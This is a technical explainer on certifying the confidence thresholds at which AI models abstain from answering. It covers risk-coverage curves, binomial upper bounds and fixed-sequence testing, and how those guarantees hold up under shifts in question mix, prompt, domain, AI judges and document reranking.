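# Moving an abstention threshold to a new domain without labelled data

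## What an abstention threshold is and how it is set

Selective prediction lets an AI system decline to answer some questions. The system gives each answer a confidence score. If the score reaches a fixed threshold, the system gives the answer. Otherwise it abstains, and the user gets an "I don't know" or a referral to a person. Researchers have studied such rules since the 1950s, and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) adapted them to deep networks. A developer normally chooses the threshold using questions with known answers, often from a public benchmark, and then runs the system on a different kind of question, for which no one has yet recorded the correct answers. The error rate measured on the benchmark may not hold for these new questions.

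Two numbers describe how such a system behaves. The answer rate is the share of questions it answers; many papers call this coverage, and some call it participation. The selective risk is the error rate among the questions it answers. The base error rate μ is the error rate when the model answers everything. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, measured the answer rate and selective risk on PopQA, a set of factual questions that leans towards obscure subjects. When simply asked for answers, OpenAI's small model GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those answers wrong. When the researchers kept only the answers with the highest stated confidence, down to an answer rate of 56%, the selective risk fell to 32%. Counted over all questions asked, that is about 18 wrong answers per 100. A system can always lower this second figure by refusing more, whether or not it refuses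 the questions it is most likely to get wrong.

Lowering the threshold raises the answer rate and usually raises the selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against answer rate, with one point for every threshold. It ends at μ, the selective risk when the system answers everything.

### Ranking and calibration

The better the score ranks the answers, the lower the curve runs. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with an ideal score that places every right answer above every wrong one. With the ideal score, selective risk is zero until the system has given all its right answers, at an answer rate of 1 − μ. At a higher answer rate c, it is 1 − (1 − μ)/c. Real scores fall well short of this. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested a reading-comprehension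 model on an even mix of familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question, with selective risk limited to 20%. The model could answer 48% of the questions when its own top probability was the score, compared with 75% under a perfect ranking of the same answers.

A score can rank answers well without being calibrated. A score is calibrated if it can be read as a probability, so that about 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are right. The risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the scores. For example, halving both the scores and the threshold keeps the same answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore require only that a score rank answers sensibly. Rabanser and Papernot add that the common ways of recalibrating a model, which apply one increasing function to all scores, do little to improve selective prediction because they rarely change the order.

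The threshold is a number on the score's scale, so moving it to a new domain is delicate. Suppose a model ranks its answers to new questions as well as before but scores all of them 0.1 higher. The curve is unchanged, but a threshold of 0.7 now lets through answers that would previously have scored 0.6, which puts the system at a riskier point on that curve.

### Certifying a threshold

Suppose the user accepts a selective risk of at most α, the risk target. The threshold is chosen using a calibration set, which is a set of labelled examples reserved for that purpose. The obvious rule, picking the lowest threshold at which the observed error rate on this set is below α, does not reliably meet the target. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample in which a rule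 of this type, even with a small safety margin, exceeds the target on data from the same distribution as the calibration set.

Part of the trouble is ordinary sampling error, and the rest comes from the search. As the threshold falls, each extra right answer lowers the observed error rate a little and each extra wrong answer raises it by more. The rate therefore fluctuates, and a search for the lowest passing threshold tends to stop where the rate is low by chance. Standard conformal risk control, a widely used method for tuning such parameters, assumes that the loss moves in only one direction as the parameter changes. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, notes that selective prediction breaks this assumption and that the standard method can then fail arbitrarily badly.

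A certified threshold is one whose selective risk has an upper confidence bound of at most α. One way to find it comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, who treat each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test:

1. Choose α, the failure probability δ (the allowed chance that an unlucky calibration sample yields a bad threshold) and a list of candidate thresholds. Do this before looking at the calibration labels.
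2. Sort the calibration set by score. For each candidate, count the answers at or above it, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. Compute the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound. This is the error rate b at which n independent answers would contain k or fewer errors with probability exactly δ, that is, P(Binomial(n, b) ≤ k) = δ.
4. Test the candidates from the strictest to the most permissive. A candidate passes if its bound is at most α. Stop at the first failure and use the last candidate that passed. If none passed, the system has no certified threshold and abstains on everything.

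If the true error rate were higher than the bound b in step 3, a result with this few errors would occur less than a fraction δ of the time. Software usually computes b as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. With no errors, it reduces to 1 − δ^(1/n). Geifman and El-Yaniv use the same binomial bound and point out that simpler formulas, such as Hoeffding's inequality, only approximate it and are looser.

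Very strict candidate thresholds can leave too few answers to pass, even if every answer is correct. At δ = 10%, 21 answers without an error still give an upper bound of 10.4% on the error rate. A scan that started with such a threshold would stop immediately, so Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues skip candidates with fewer than 25 answers, and Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, skips those with fewer than 20.

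In an invented example, a calibration set holds 300 questions and the model gets 60 wrong, so μ is 20%. The user sets both α and δ to 10% and lists five candidates.

| Threshold | Answers (n) | Errors (k) | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 9.4% | passes |
| 0.8 | 80 | 3 | 3.8% | 8.2% | passes |
| 0.7 | 120 | 7 | 5.8% | 9.6% | passes |
| 0.6 | 150 | 12 | 8.0% | 11.6% | fails, scan stops |
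| 0.5 | 200 | 13 | 6.5% | 9.3% | not tested |

The procedure returns 0.7, and the system answers 40% of the calibration questions. At 0.6 the observed error rate is still below the target, but 150 answers are too few to exclude a true rate above 10%. The scan stops there, so it never tests 0.5, where the bound would pass and the system would answer 67% of the questions. The bound would pass at 0.5 because the model happened to make only one error in the 50 answers between 0.6 and 0.5.

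Stopping at the first failure keeps the chance of ending on a bad threshold, one whose true selective risk exceeds α, to at most δ, however long the list. *Learn then Test* proves this in general form, and *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) also sets out the proof. The scan can end on a bad threshold only if the first bad threshold on the list passes the test, and the Clopper–Pearson bound lets that happen with probability at most δ. This is called fixed-sequence testing. The developer may choose any order without consulting the calibration data, but strict to permissive is the natural choice because strict thresholds are the most likely to pass.

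A developer who wants to be free to pick any passing candidate must test each one more strictly. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) divides δ equally among K candidates and tests each at δ/K. In the example, each candidate would then be tested at a failure probability of 2%, and none of the five would pass. Geifman and El-Yaniv run fewer tests by using a binary search over the sorted scores. The number of tests is only about log₂ of the sample size, and they split δ among those.

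*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) takes the most permissive passing threshold from a grid of 100, without stopping at a failure or dividing δ across the grid. The fixed-sequence proof does not cover this rule, which would return 0.5 in the example.

### What the guarantee covers

If we redrew the calibration set many times and ran the whole procedure on each draw, at most a share δ of the draws would give a threshold whose true selective risk is above α. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their version on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using about 5,000 images for calibration, as many for testing, and a δ of 0.1%. With a target risk of 2%, the system answered 85% of the test images and got 1.5% of those wrong. They tried six targets from 1% to 6%, and the test error stayed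 below the computed bound each time.

The guarantee applies to the average error rate over all the questions the system answers, so a low rate in one group can offset a high rate in another. Suppose that of the 120 answers above 0.7 in the example, 96 were to easy questions, with 3 errors, and 24 were to hard ones, with 4 errors. The guarantee would still be valid because the overall error rate is 5.8%, even though the rate on hard questions is 17%.

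It also requires the calibration examples and the future questions to come from the same distribution. Moving a threshold depends on this condition, which is usually formalized as exchangeability. Examples are exchangeable if shuffling the calibration and future examples together would leave their joint probability unchanged, so that only chance decides which ones the developer labelled. The binomial calculation in step 3 relies on a stronger property, that the examples are independent draws from a single distribution.

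### Prediction sets and set coverage

Conformal prediction also relies on exchangeability but gives a different guarantee. The system returns a set of possible answers instead of one answer or none, and the set is larger when the model is less certain. A calibration step adjusts the set sizes so that the sets contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. This rate, called the set coverage, is an average over all questions, including those where the set is too large to be useful.

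Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, give a two-class example which shows that set coverage is a poor guide to the accuracy of single answers. A system with 90% set coverage might return only the right class in 80% of cases, both classes in 10% and only the wrong class in 10%. Another system with the same coverage might return both classes in 90% of cases and only the wrong class in 10%. If each system answers only when its set holds a single class, the selective risk is 11% for the first and 100% for the second.

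The second case is extreme, and in the skin-lesion images that Mehrtens and colleagues tested, single-class sets were in fact right more often than the nominal rate. They attribute this to the network's own confidence score, since the conformal procedure guarantees nothing about that subset. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) makes the wider point that coverage can be much lower than the stated level among sets an analyst selects for being informative. Requiring set coverage of a system that returns at most one answer does not help either, because an abstention then counts as a miss. As *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) observes, the constraint therefore limits the sum of errors and abstentions. The terminology adds to the difficulty, because Kotte, and Salem and colleagues, both describe their threshold procedures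 as conformal risk control, although they bound selective risk.

### Source, target and kinds of shift

The developer sets the threshold on the source data, and the system then applies it to the target data. When the two differ, exchangeability fails, which can happen in several ways.

Under covariate shift, the mix of questions changes, but the chance of each answer being right for a given question stays the same. In the example above, the error rates among accepted answers are 3% for easy questions and 17% for hard ones. If seven in ten accepted target questions are hard, the selective risk at the same threshold rises from 5.8% to 12.6%, although the model does no worse on any individual question. Because only the mix has changed, a developer who knows how much more common each kind of question is in the target can in principle correct for the shift by reweighting the source labels.

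Label shift is a change in how common each label is, while the cases with each label look the same as before. For example, a disease may be rarer in one region than in another. A classifier that makes most of its mistakes on tumours will have a higher error rate at a hospital where tumours are more common.

The right answer to a question can also change, which is often called concept shift. For example, "Who is the prime minister?" has a new right answer after some elections. The model may still give the old answer with the same confidence, so a high score that was once reliable can accompany a wrong answer.

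Real changes of domain tend to mix these. Mehrtens and colleagues trained tumour classifiers on tissue images from three clinics, calibrated prediction sets there, and applied them to images from two others. The sets' coverage no longer met its guarantee. The guarantee also failed on images from the original clinics when they resampled the test set to change the proportion of tumours. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored the guarantee, but a developer in a new domain usually lacks such labels.

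## The same questions with a harder mix or a new prompt

The simplest test of a moved threshold keeps the same benchmark and changes only the mix of questions or the prompt. Salem and colleagues ran both tests on ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions from standardized tests. They also moved thresholds between benchmarks, which changes more things at once. They used three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The confidence score was the probability a model gave to its chosen option, relative to the other options. The risk target α was 10% and the failure probability δ was 5%.

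In each of 500 trials, Salem and colleagues split the questions at random into a calibration half and a test half, and counted a violation if the selective risk measured on the test half exceeded 10%. Even without a shift, this happened in 11% of trials for Qwen and 9% for Llama and Gemma. They attribute the violations to a loose upper bound in small calibration sets, but a loose bound makes thresholds stricter and violations rarer. A more likely cause is their selection rule, which the proof for fixed-sequence testing does not cover. The test procedure also adds violations, because the measured risk on only 586 questions varies around the true risk, and when the calibration half happens to contain few errors, the test half contains more. The baseline violation rate for these experiments is therefore about 10%.

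### The mix of scores and the error rate at each score

The selective risk at a threshold t is an average of error rates:

R(t) = Σ p(s) e(s) / Σ p(s), where both sums run over the scores s ≥ t.

Here p(s) is the share of questions with score s, and e(s) is the error rate among answers with that score. If the threshold stays fixed, the risk can change only if the mix of scores p or the error rates e change.

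In an invented example, the scores fall into three bands (high, middle and low), and the user accepts a selective risk of 7%. The threshold lets through the high and middle bands.

| Data | Share of questions (high / middle / low) | Error rates (high / middle / low) | Answer rate | Selective risk | Risk if everything is answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 50 / 30 / 20% | 2 / 10 / 30% | 80% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
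| Target with a harder mix | 20 / 50 / 30% | 2 / 10 / 30% | 70% | 7.7% | 14.4% |
| Target with more errors at each score | 50 / 30 / 20% | 5 / 25 / 50% | 80% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| Easier target | 50 / 30 / 20% | 1 / 4 / 10% | 80% | 2.1% | 3.7% |

On the source, the selective risk is (0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 10%) / 0.8 = 5%. With the harder mix, every band is as reliable as before, but most of the answers come from the middle band, so the risk rises above the target. When the error rates rise instead, the answer rate stays at 80% and the problem can't be detected from the scores. On the easier target, the system could answer every question and keep its risk well below 7%, but with the old threshold it still refuses a fifth of them.

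A change of mix cannot raise the risk above the highest error rate among the accepted scores, which is 10% here. A user with a risk target of 10% could therefore have kept this threshold under any mix of the three bands. This limit does not hold if the error rates within the bands rise.

But a threshold set to maximize the answer rate usually lets in some answers that are individually riskier than the target, because safer answers offset them in the average. The same effect occurs in lists of scientific discoveries. In *The edge of discovery*, Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022) simulated a standard procedure that keeps the expected share of false discoveries at 5%. In some settings, the last discovery to make the list was false more than 30% of the time. They propose controlling the error rate at the cutoff itself. Applied to an abstention threshold, this rule would protect against a changed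 mix of scores, as long as errors become rarer as confidence rises, but it would lower the answer rate.

The mix and the error rates often change together. With the harder mix and the higher error rates from the table, the selective risk is 19.3%, or 14.3 points above the source. The harder mix accounts for 2.7 points of that increase if it is applied before the higher error rates, and 6.8 points if it is applied after them.

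Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid choosing an order by comparing source and target error rates on a shared mix, which gives most weight to cases frequent in both. They count the remaining differences, from the source mix to the shared mix and from the shared mix to the target mix, as the effect of the mix. For the accepted answers in the example, their formula attributes 9.7 points to the error rates and 4.6 to the mix. The method works for any feature of the data, including a confidence score, but it needs some labels from the target.

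Medical researchers make a similar distinction when they test a prediction model on new patients. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* separates the effect of a different mix of patients from the effect of wrong model coefficients. To do this, it compares how well the model ranks the new patients with how well it would rank them if its coefficients were correct.

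Changing the mix of questions can also change the error rate at a given score. If a model gives a score of 0.8 to both easy and hard questions but gets the hard ones wrong more often, a larger share of hard questions raises the error rate at 0.8.

### A harder mix of science questions

For the mixture experiment, Salem and colleagues sorted the ARC questions into easy, medium and hard thirds by each model's own confidence. The calibration set contained equal numbers of each. In the test set, half the questions were hard, a third were medium and a sixth were easy. They then repeated the experiment, sorting the questions by a different model's confidence, with Llama's scores used for Qwen and Qwen's for the other two models. The table gives the share of trials with a violation.

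| Model | No shift | Own difficulty, one threshold | Own difficulty, separate thresholds | Other model's difficulty, one threshold | Other model's difficulty, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% | 0% | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 32% | 0% | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 15% | 11% | 39% | 7% |

With a single threshold and the models' own difficulty groups, the average selective risk stayed below the target for all three models. For Qwen it rose from 7.0% to 9.9%, close enough to the target that normal variation between trials put nearly half of them over it. The standard deviation across trials was 2.8 points, so most violations were by a few points.

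Qwen's threshold was vulnerable because it let in some very unreliable answers. Without a shift, Qwen answered 85% of the questions at the certified threshold, with a risk of 7.0%. At a more permissive fixed threshold, it answered 90% with a risk of 8.7%. These averages imply that about 38% of the additional answers were wrong. The error rate near the cutoff was therefore far above the target, and the harder mix contained more questions of this kind.

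When a model's own confidence defines the groups, the shift changes the mix of scores but not the error rate at each score. It also moves the scores in the direction that hurts a confidence threshold, so Salem and colleagues were right to check whether their design had caused the failure. When another model defines difficulty, the error rate at a given score can rise too. This may explain why Gemma's violations rose from 15% to 39%. Gemma's confidence ranks its answers poorly, and the questions that Qwen found hard probably included many that Gemma got wrong with high confidence.

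The same paper also set thresholds on only hard or only easy questions, first defining difficulty by the model's own confidence. With a threshold set on hard questions, the model answered none of the easy ones. After recalibration on easy questions, it answered all of them, with an error rate of 0.8%. With a threshold set on easy questions, it abstained on every hard one, but only because the questions were grouped by the same confidence score the threshold used. When another model defined difficulty, Qwen answered some hard questions with its easy-question threshold and got 23% of them wrong.

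A change in how often each option is the right answer can be harder to notice. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested language models that choose from a fixed list of options. One task was to sort news articles by topic, and they made some topics up to 100 times as common as others. They used a certified threshold with a risk target of 10%. When the imbalance rose from 10:1 to 100:1, Qwen3-4B's answer rate went from 93% to 94%, but its selective risk rose from 6.1% to 8.6%. At 100:1, a fifth of the simulated streams of articles exceeded the risk target.

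Detectors that monitored the model's confidence caught at most 1% of these shifts. The scores had hardly changed, so the additional errors probably came from the model being wrong more often at the same scores. A test that counted how often the model predicted each topic caught 95% of the shifts with a smaller Qwen model and 99% with Qwen3-4B.

### Separate thresholds for each group

Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions removed most of the violations in the mixture experiment. Each group has to meet the risk target on its own, so a new mix of the groups cannot raise the overall risk above the target. But the mix within a group can still change. The system must also assign each new question to a group, so if another model defines difficulty, that model has to run on every question.

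Testing several groups also multiplies the chances of an unlucky threshold. Salem and colleagues therefore propose a hierarchical method, which arranges the groups in a tree with all questions at the top and the difficulty groups at the bottom:

1. Divide δ equally among the groups in the tree. With five groups and a δ of 5%, each gets 1%.
2. Find a threshold for each of the smallest groups.
3. Find a threshold for each larger group, using only the calibration questions that the smaller groups left unanswered. These are harder than average, and they are also the ones this threshold will have to handle in use.
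4. For a new question, try the threshold of its smallest group first, then those of the larger groups. If the score passes none of them, abstain.

Dividing δ makes each threshold harder to certify. At a risk target of 10%, a group needs 29 answers without an error when δ is 5%, and 44 when it is 1%. On ARC without a shift, the hierarchical method had no violations for Qwen or Llama and a 3% violation rate for Gemma. But the answer rate fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen, from 70% to 48% for Llama and from 29% to 8% for Gemma. For Qwen, dividing δ accounted for about 11 of the 37 percentage points lost. Most of the remaining loss came from calibrating the larger groups on leftover questions.

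A further comparison suggests that the hierarchical method was safer mainly because it answered fewer questions. Salem and colleagues set a single threshold to match the hierarchical method's answer rate, then compared the two on the difficulty group with the most violations. Without a shift, this group exceeded the target in 1.0% of trials for Qwen under either method, and for Llama in 2.0% with the single threshold and 2.2% with the hierarchy. Under the harder mix, the two methods tied for Qwen and Llama, while for Gemma the hierarchy did somewhat better, with violations in 5.4% of trials against 8.6% for the single threshold. The ordinary certified threshold, which answered far more questions, had worst-group violation rates of 70% to 96%.

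This near-tie makes sense when the groups are slices of the confidence score. A separate test for each slice stops the safest answers from offsetting the riskiest, and a stricter single threshold removes the riskiest answers directly. With the single threshold, a developer would still need to find the right answer rate, which the hierarchical method does automatically.

A stricter threshold can make a classifier less accurate on some groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues studied image and text classifiers that had learned misleading shortcuts. One classifier relied partly on gender to predict hair colour in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Raising its threshold lowered its accuracy on the group where it was already least accurate, because its most confident answers for that group were more often wrong. On a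 text task, answering half as often raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. Setting a separate threshold for a group like the one in CelebA could at best make the classifier abstain on most of that group. Jones and colleagues got better results by retraining the models to be similarly accurate on all groups.

### A new prompt

In the prompt experiment, the ARC questions and their right answers stayed the same. Salem and colleagues set a threshold with a default prompt, then used it with two new prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one in formal academic language. They also recalibrated the threshold for each new prompt. The table's count of wrong answers is the answer rate multiplied by the selective risk.

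| Model and prompt | Answer rate, old threshold | Selective risk, old threshold | Wrong answers per 100 questions asked | Answer rate, recalibrated | Selective risk, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, default | 87% | 7.3% | 6.3 | 87% | 7.3% |
| Qwen, reasoning | 67% | 20.3% | 13.7 | 36% | 6.7% |
| Qwen, formal | 90% | 7.8% | 7.0 | 90% | 7.8% |
| Llama, default | 73% | 7.7% | 5.6 | 73% | 7.7% |
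| Llama, reasoning | 53% | 4.3% | 2.3 | 64% | 7.5% |
| Llama, formal | 81% | 9.9% | 8.0 | 76% | 7.4% |
| Gemma, default | 52% | 7.3% | 3.8 | 52% | 7.3% |
| Gemma, reasoning | 35% | 4.8% | 1.7 | 46% | 7.1% |
| Gemma, formal | 50% | 6.2% | 3.1 | 60% | 7.3% |

The reasoning prompt raised Qwen's selective risk to twice the target. Salem and colleagues say the old threshold became too permissive because the prompt spreads the model's probability more thinly, which lowers the scores even of right answers. But lower scores alone would make the threshold stricter. If Qwen had given the same answers with less confidence, some would have dropped below the threshold and none would have risen above it, so the number of wrong answers could only have fallen. Instead it more than doubled, to 13.7 per 100 questions, which is more than the 12.6 Qwen got wrong with the default prompt when it answered everything.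 The reasoning prompt must therefore have led Qwen to choose more wrong options, many of them with scores above the threshold.

Errors most likely became more common at a given score. The lower answer rate and higher risk don't prove this, since the harder mix in the three-band example produced both. But a change of mix alone could explain a risk of 20% only if nearly half of Qwen's accepted answers scored just above the threshold, where about 38% were wrong.

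Lower confidence better explains why Llama and Gemma gave fewer answers and made fewer mistakes. Salem and colleagues suggest that reasoning moved these models' probability towards the right options, but that should have made them answer more often.

Other experiments have found that reasoning makes models more confident. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested seven models on MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. The probability of the chosen letter was higher on average when the model wrote out its reasoning first than when it answered directly, and it rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. Even on questions where a model chose the same option both ways, reasoning worsened calibration in all seven models. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) also reports that longer reasoning can raise the confidence of small models without a matching gain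 in accuracy.

These findings could explain how wrong answers get past a threshold, but not why all three models in the ARC experiment answered fewer questions. The difference may come from when the researchers read the score. Salem and colleagues say their score needs a single pass through the model, which doesn't settle whether the model had written any reasoning before they read it.

Changing the prompt can change the scores even when the answers stay the same. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took fixed answers from five open models on four datasets and measured the probability of each answer's words after different prompts. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the answer's original prompt, which asked for a guess and a stated probability. A threshold of 0.5 would be well above the average score in the first case and well below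 it in the second.

The ranking of the answers by score also changed. The chance that a right answer outscored a wrong one rose from 57% to 76% on average, and it rose in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. Shifting the threshold to match the new scale would therefore not restore the old risk-coverage curve. The instruction in the prompt accounted for most of the change in how the scores compared with the models' stated confidence, and where the answer began accounted for little.

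Small changes in wording often have less effect. When Zong and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini four paraphrases of the same prompt, the quality of its stated confidence barely changed. The formal prompt was also harmless for Qwen and Gemma, but it brought Llama's risk to 9.9%, almost exactly the target.

Changes to the answer options also have mixed effects. Saeed and colleagues added a near-duplicate of an existing option to each question. Their smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, chose the right option 72% of the time, compared with 78% when they only rotated the options. But its selective risk was also lower, 6.5% against 9.6%, because its confidence fell and it abstained more often. Removing the right option had a much worse effect, because Qwen3-4B still answered 83% of the questions on average, and all of those answers were wrong.

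Recalibration brought the risk back below the target for every model and prompt on ARC. Salem and colleagues estimate that recalibrating takes a few hundred labelled examples from the new prompt. If only the prompt has changed, the developer can reuse the old questions and their answer key, so most of the work is running the model again. The system may still be less useful after recalibration. With the reasoning prompt, Qwen could answer only 36% of the questions within the risk target, compared with 87% with the default prompt.

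## Thresholds that held: long answers, AI judges and document search

Some thresholds have still worked after a move to a new domain, without any labels from it. The best recent evidence concerns long answers, which can contain dozens of separate claims. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) have the model make its doubtful claims vaguer, which they call selective abstraction. Refusing a whole biography because of one doubtful date would discard a lot of correct material. They set thresholds on LongFact, a set of open-ended questions on 38 subjects such as astronomy and biology, and used them on FactScore, which asks for biographies.

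### Making doubtful claims vaguer

The method has five steps:

1. The model writes an answer and splits it into short claims, each stating one fact. The average answer contained about 60 claims on LongFact and 50 on FactScore.
2. The model states its confidence in each claim, from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim below the threshold, the model writes a series of vaguer versions, ending with no claim at all, and rates its confidence in each.
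4. The system keeps the most specific version with a confidence above the threshold.
5. The model turns the selected claims back into running text.

Suppose a model writes that a bridge opened on 4 May 1931, with a confidence of 60. Vaguer versions of the claim are May 1931 (75), 1931 (90) and the 1930s (97). With a threshold of 80, the final answer gives only the year.

Goren and colleagues measure how much information the system retains, because it rarely drops a claim completely and an answer rate would miss most of what the reader loses. A claim about a person scores 1 − log(people who fit the claim) / log(all people), using counts from the Wikidata database. "Born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28.

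The loss is the share of claims that are wrong. An AI fact-checker searches Wikipedia and marks a claim wrong if it finds a contradiction or no support, so a true but obscure fact counts as an error. On 500 claims that people had also checked, its precision was 92% and its recall 90.5%.

The researchers choose the threshold using a set of calibration claims. For each claim, they find the lowest threshold at which the version the system keeps is correct. If the original claim is correct, this value is 0. If the bridge opened in June 1931, it is 75, the point at which the system stops naming May. They sort the n values from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the risk target. With 99 claims and a risk target of 10%, that is the 90th smallest value.

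This rule works because a true claim normally stays true as it gets vaguer, so a higher threshold can only remove errors. Selective risk, the error rate among the claims that remain, does not always fall as the threshold rises. The rule does have to count a claim reduced to nothing as correct, so it limits wrong claims as a share of all claims originally made, which is weaker than limiting them as a share of the claims the reader sees. It is also set to meet the target error rate exactly, so the threshold from any one calibration set can give a rate above or below the target and is not certified.

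The formal guarantee allows a margin around the target. The calculation of this margin assumes that claims are exchangeable, but claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. In their tests within LongFact, Goren and colleagues calibrated on 30% of 76 prompts, which gave about 1,400 claims from only 23 answers. The true margin is therefore probably wider than the calculated one.

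### From general questions to biographies

Goren and colleagues tested the transfer from LongFact to FactScore with five models: GPT-5.2, two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, and two of Alibaba's Qwen3. Stricter targets on LongFact produced lower risk on FactScore, and the measured risk stayed "broadly aligned" with the targets. The match was closest at strict targets, but looser overall than on LongFact itself. The results appear in a graph of averages over the five models, with no figures for the gap between risk and target at each point.

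The averaging matters because the models differed in which benchmark they did worse on. Averaged over all levels of detail, gpt-oss-20b's risk was between 56% and 62% on FactScore and between 26% and 30% on LongFact (95% confidence intervals). The other open models also did worse on FactScore, but GPT-5.2 did better, with 6% to 9% on FactScore and 11% to 14% on LongFact. If the open models overshot their targets and GPT-5.2 undershot, the errors would partly cancel in the average, which would not help a developer who uses only one model.

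Strict targets may have held best because they leave little detail in the answers. On ten biographies, gpt-oss-20b with a threshold of 80 kept 36% of its information, and 64% of its claims were still wrong. Reaching a risk of 10% would require a threshold close to the top of the scale, where few specific claims remain on either benchmark.

### Judging unfamiliar chatbots

Thresholds also held in earlier work on AI judges, language models that compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A judge makes an error when it disagrees with the human choice. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) certified their thresholds with the fixed-sequence test, using 500 human-labelled comparisons and a failure probability of 10%.

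The system uses three judges in order of cost, starting with Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If a judge's confidence is below its threshold, the system passes the comparison to the next judge, and it abstains if all three fall short. Each judge has its own threshold, and the total failure probability is split equally among the three. To score a judge's confidence, the system prompts it five times, each time with a different set of example verdicts, and averages the probabilities. Each prompt simulates an annotator, and the score is low when the five annotators disagree.

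A developer who calibrates judges today will want to use them on chatbots that don't exist yet. Jung and colleagues simulated this with ChatArena, a collection of real conversations in which people compared chatbots. They repeated the experiment over 1,000 random splits, each with no chatbot in both the calibration and test parts. The table shows their agreement rates converted into risks.

| Risk target | Answer rate | Average selective risk | Splits with a violation |
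|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 26.6% | 0% |
| 25% | 91% | 24.7% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 72% | 19.2% | 9.2% |
| 15% | 55% | 14.8% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 32% | 9.9% | 9.3% |

The violation rate stayed below 10% at every target, though the first row is a weak test because the judges met that target without abstaining. At a target of 15%, using different chatbots in the two parts reduced the share of comparisons the system answered from 63% to 55%, but the violation rate was 9.0% either way.

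At a target of 15%, it is puzzling that only 9% of splits exceeded the limit, because the average risk is just 0.2 points below it. Even if every test used all 5,200 comparisons in the collection, chance alone would typically move the measured risk by about 0.7 points, which should put far more splits over the limit. Either the results varied much less than samples of this size normally do, or the splits that exceeded the limit did so by a wide margin.

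The shift was also mild. The chatbots were divided at random, so both sides included strong and weak ones, and the judges, the prompt and the kind of user stayed the same. A harder test would be to calibrate on last year's chatbots and judge this year's, whose answers may be better and more difficult to tell apart.

The score that works best for one task and model may not work best for other tasks or newer models. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4's stated confidence on the AlpacaEval benchmark ranked a verdict that matched the human choice above a mismatched one only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. With simulated annotators, the figure was 72%. Two years later, Goren and colleagues found that stated confidence worked best among the scores they compared for gpt-oss-120b. It ranked a true claim above a false one 74% of the time.

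### Document search

Search systems often have a reranker, a model that scores each retrieved document for relevance and sorts the list. If none of the documents seems to fit, the system can abstain. *Towards Trustworthy Reranking* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Faysse and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways to turn the scores of ten documents into a single confidence score. The simplest is the standard deviation of the scores, which needs no labels. Another is a weighted sum of the sorted scores, with the weights fitted to labelled queries to predict the quality of the ranking.

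To test the fitted score under a shift, they took one reranker, ember-v1, fitted the score's weights on each of six datasets in turn and applied those weights to the other five. This tests whether the confidence score transfers, but not whether a threshold does. They measured how well the score picked out the queries to refuse, on a scale where 0% is refusing at random and 100% is refusing with perfect knowledge.

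| Source dataset | Relevant documents per query | Fitted score on the other datasets | Spread on the same datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMARCO | 1.1 | 34.9% | 32.2% |
| StackOverflow | 1.2 | 20.6% | 30.7% |
| Alloprof | 1.3 | 31.4% | 32.7% |
| CMedQAv1 | 1.8 | 34.2% | 31.1% |
| AskUbuntu | 3.6 | 34.2% | 32.1% |
| SciDocs | 4.9 | 11.6% | 23.5% |

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues conclude that fitted scores are generally not robust to a change of domain. They attribute the differences mainly to the number of relevant documents per query. In SciDocs, about half of the ten documents are relevant, and the fit gave positive weights to five of the scores and negative weights to the other five. The result is higher when there is a clear gap between the top and bottom halves of the list. On a dataset with one relevant document per query, a single document stands out in a good ranking, so the same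 weights give a misleading result. Fitted weights transferred well between similar datasets, for example from StackOverflow to Alloprof.

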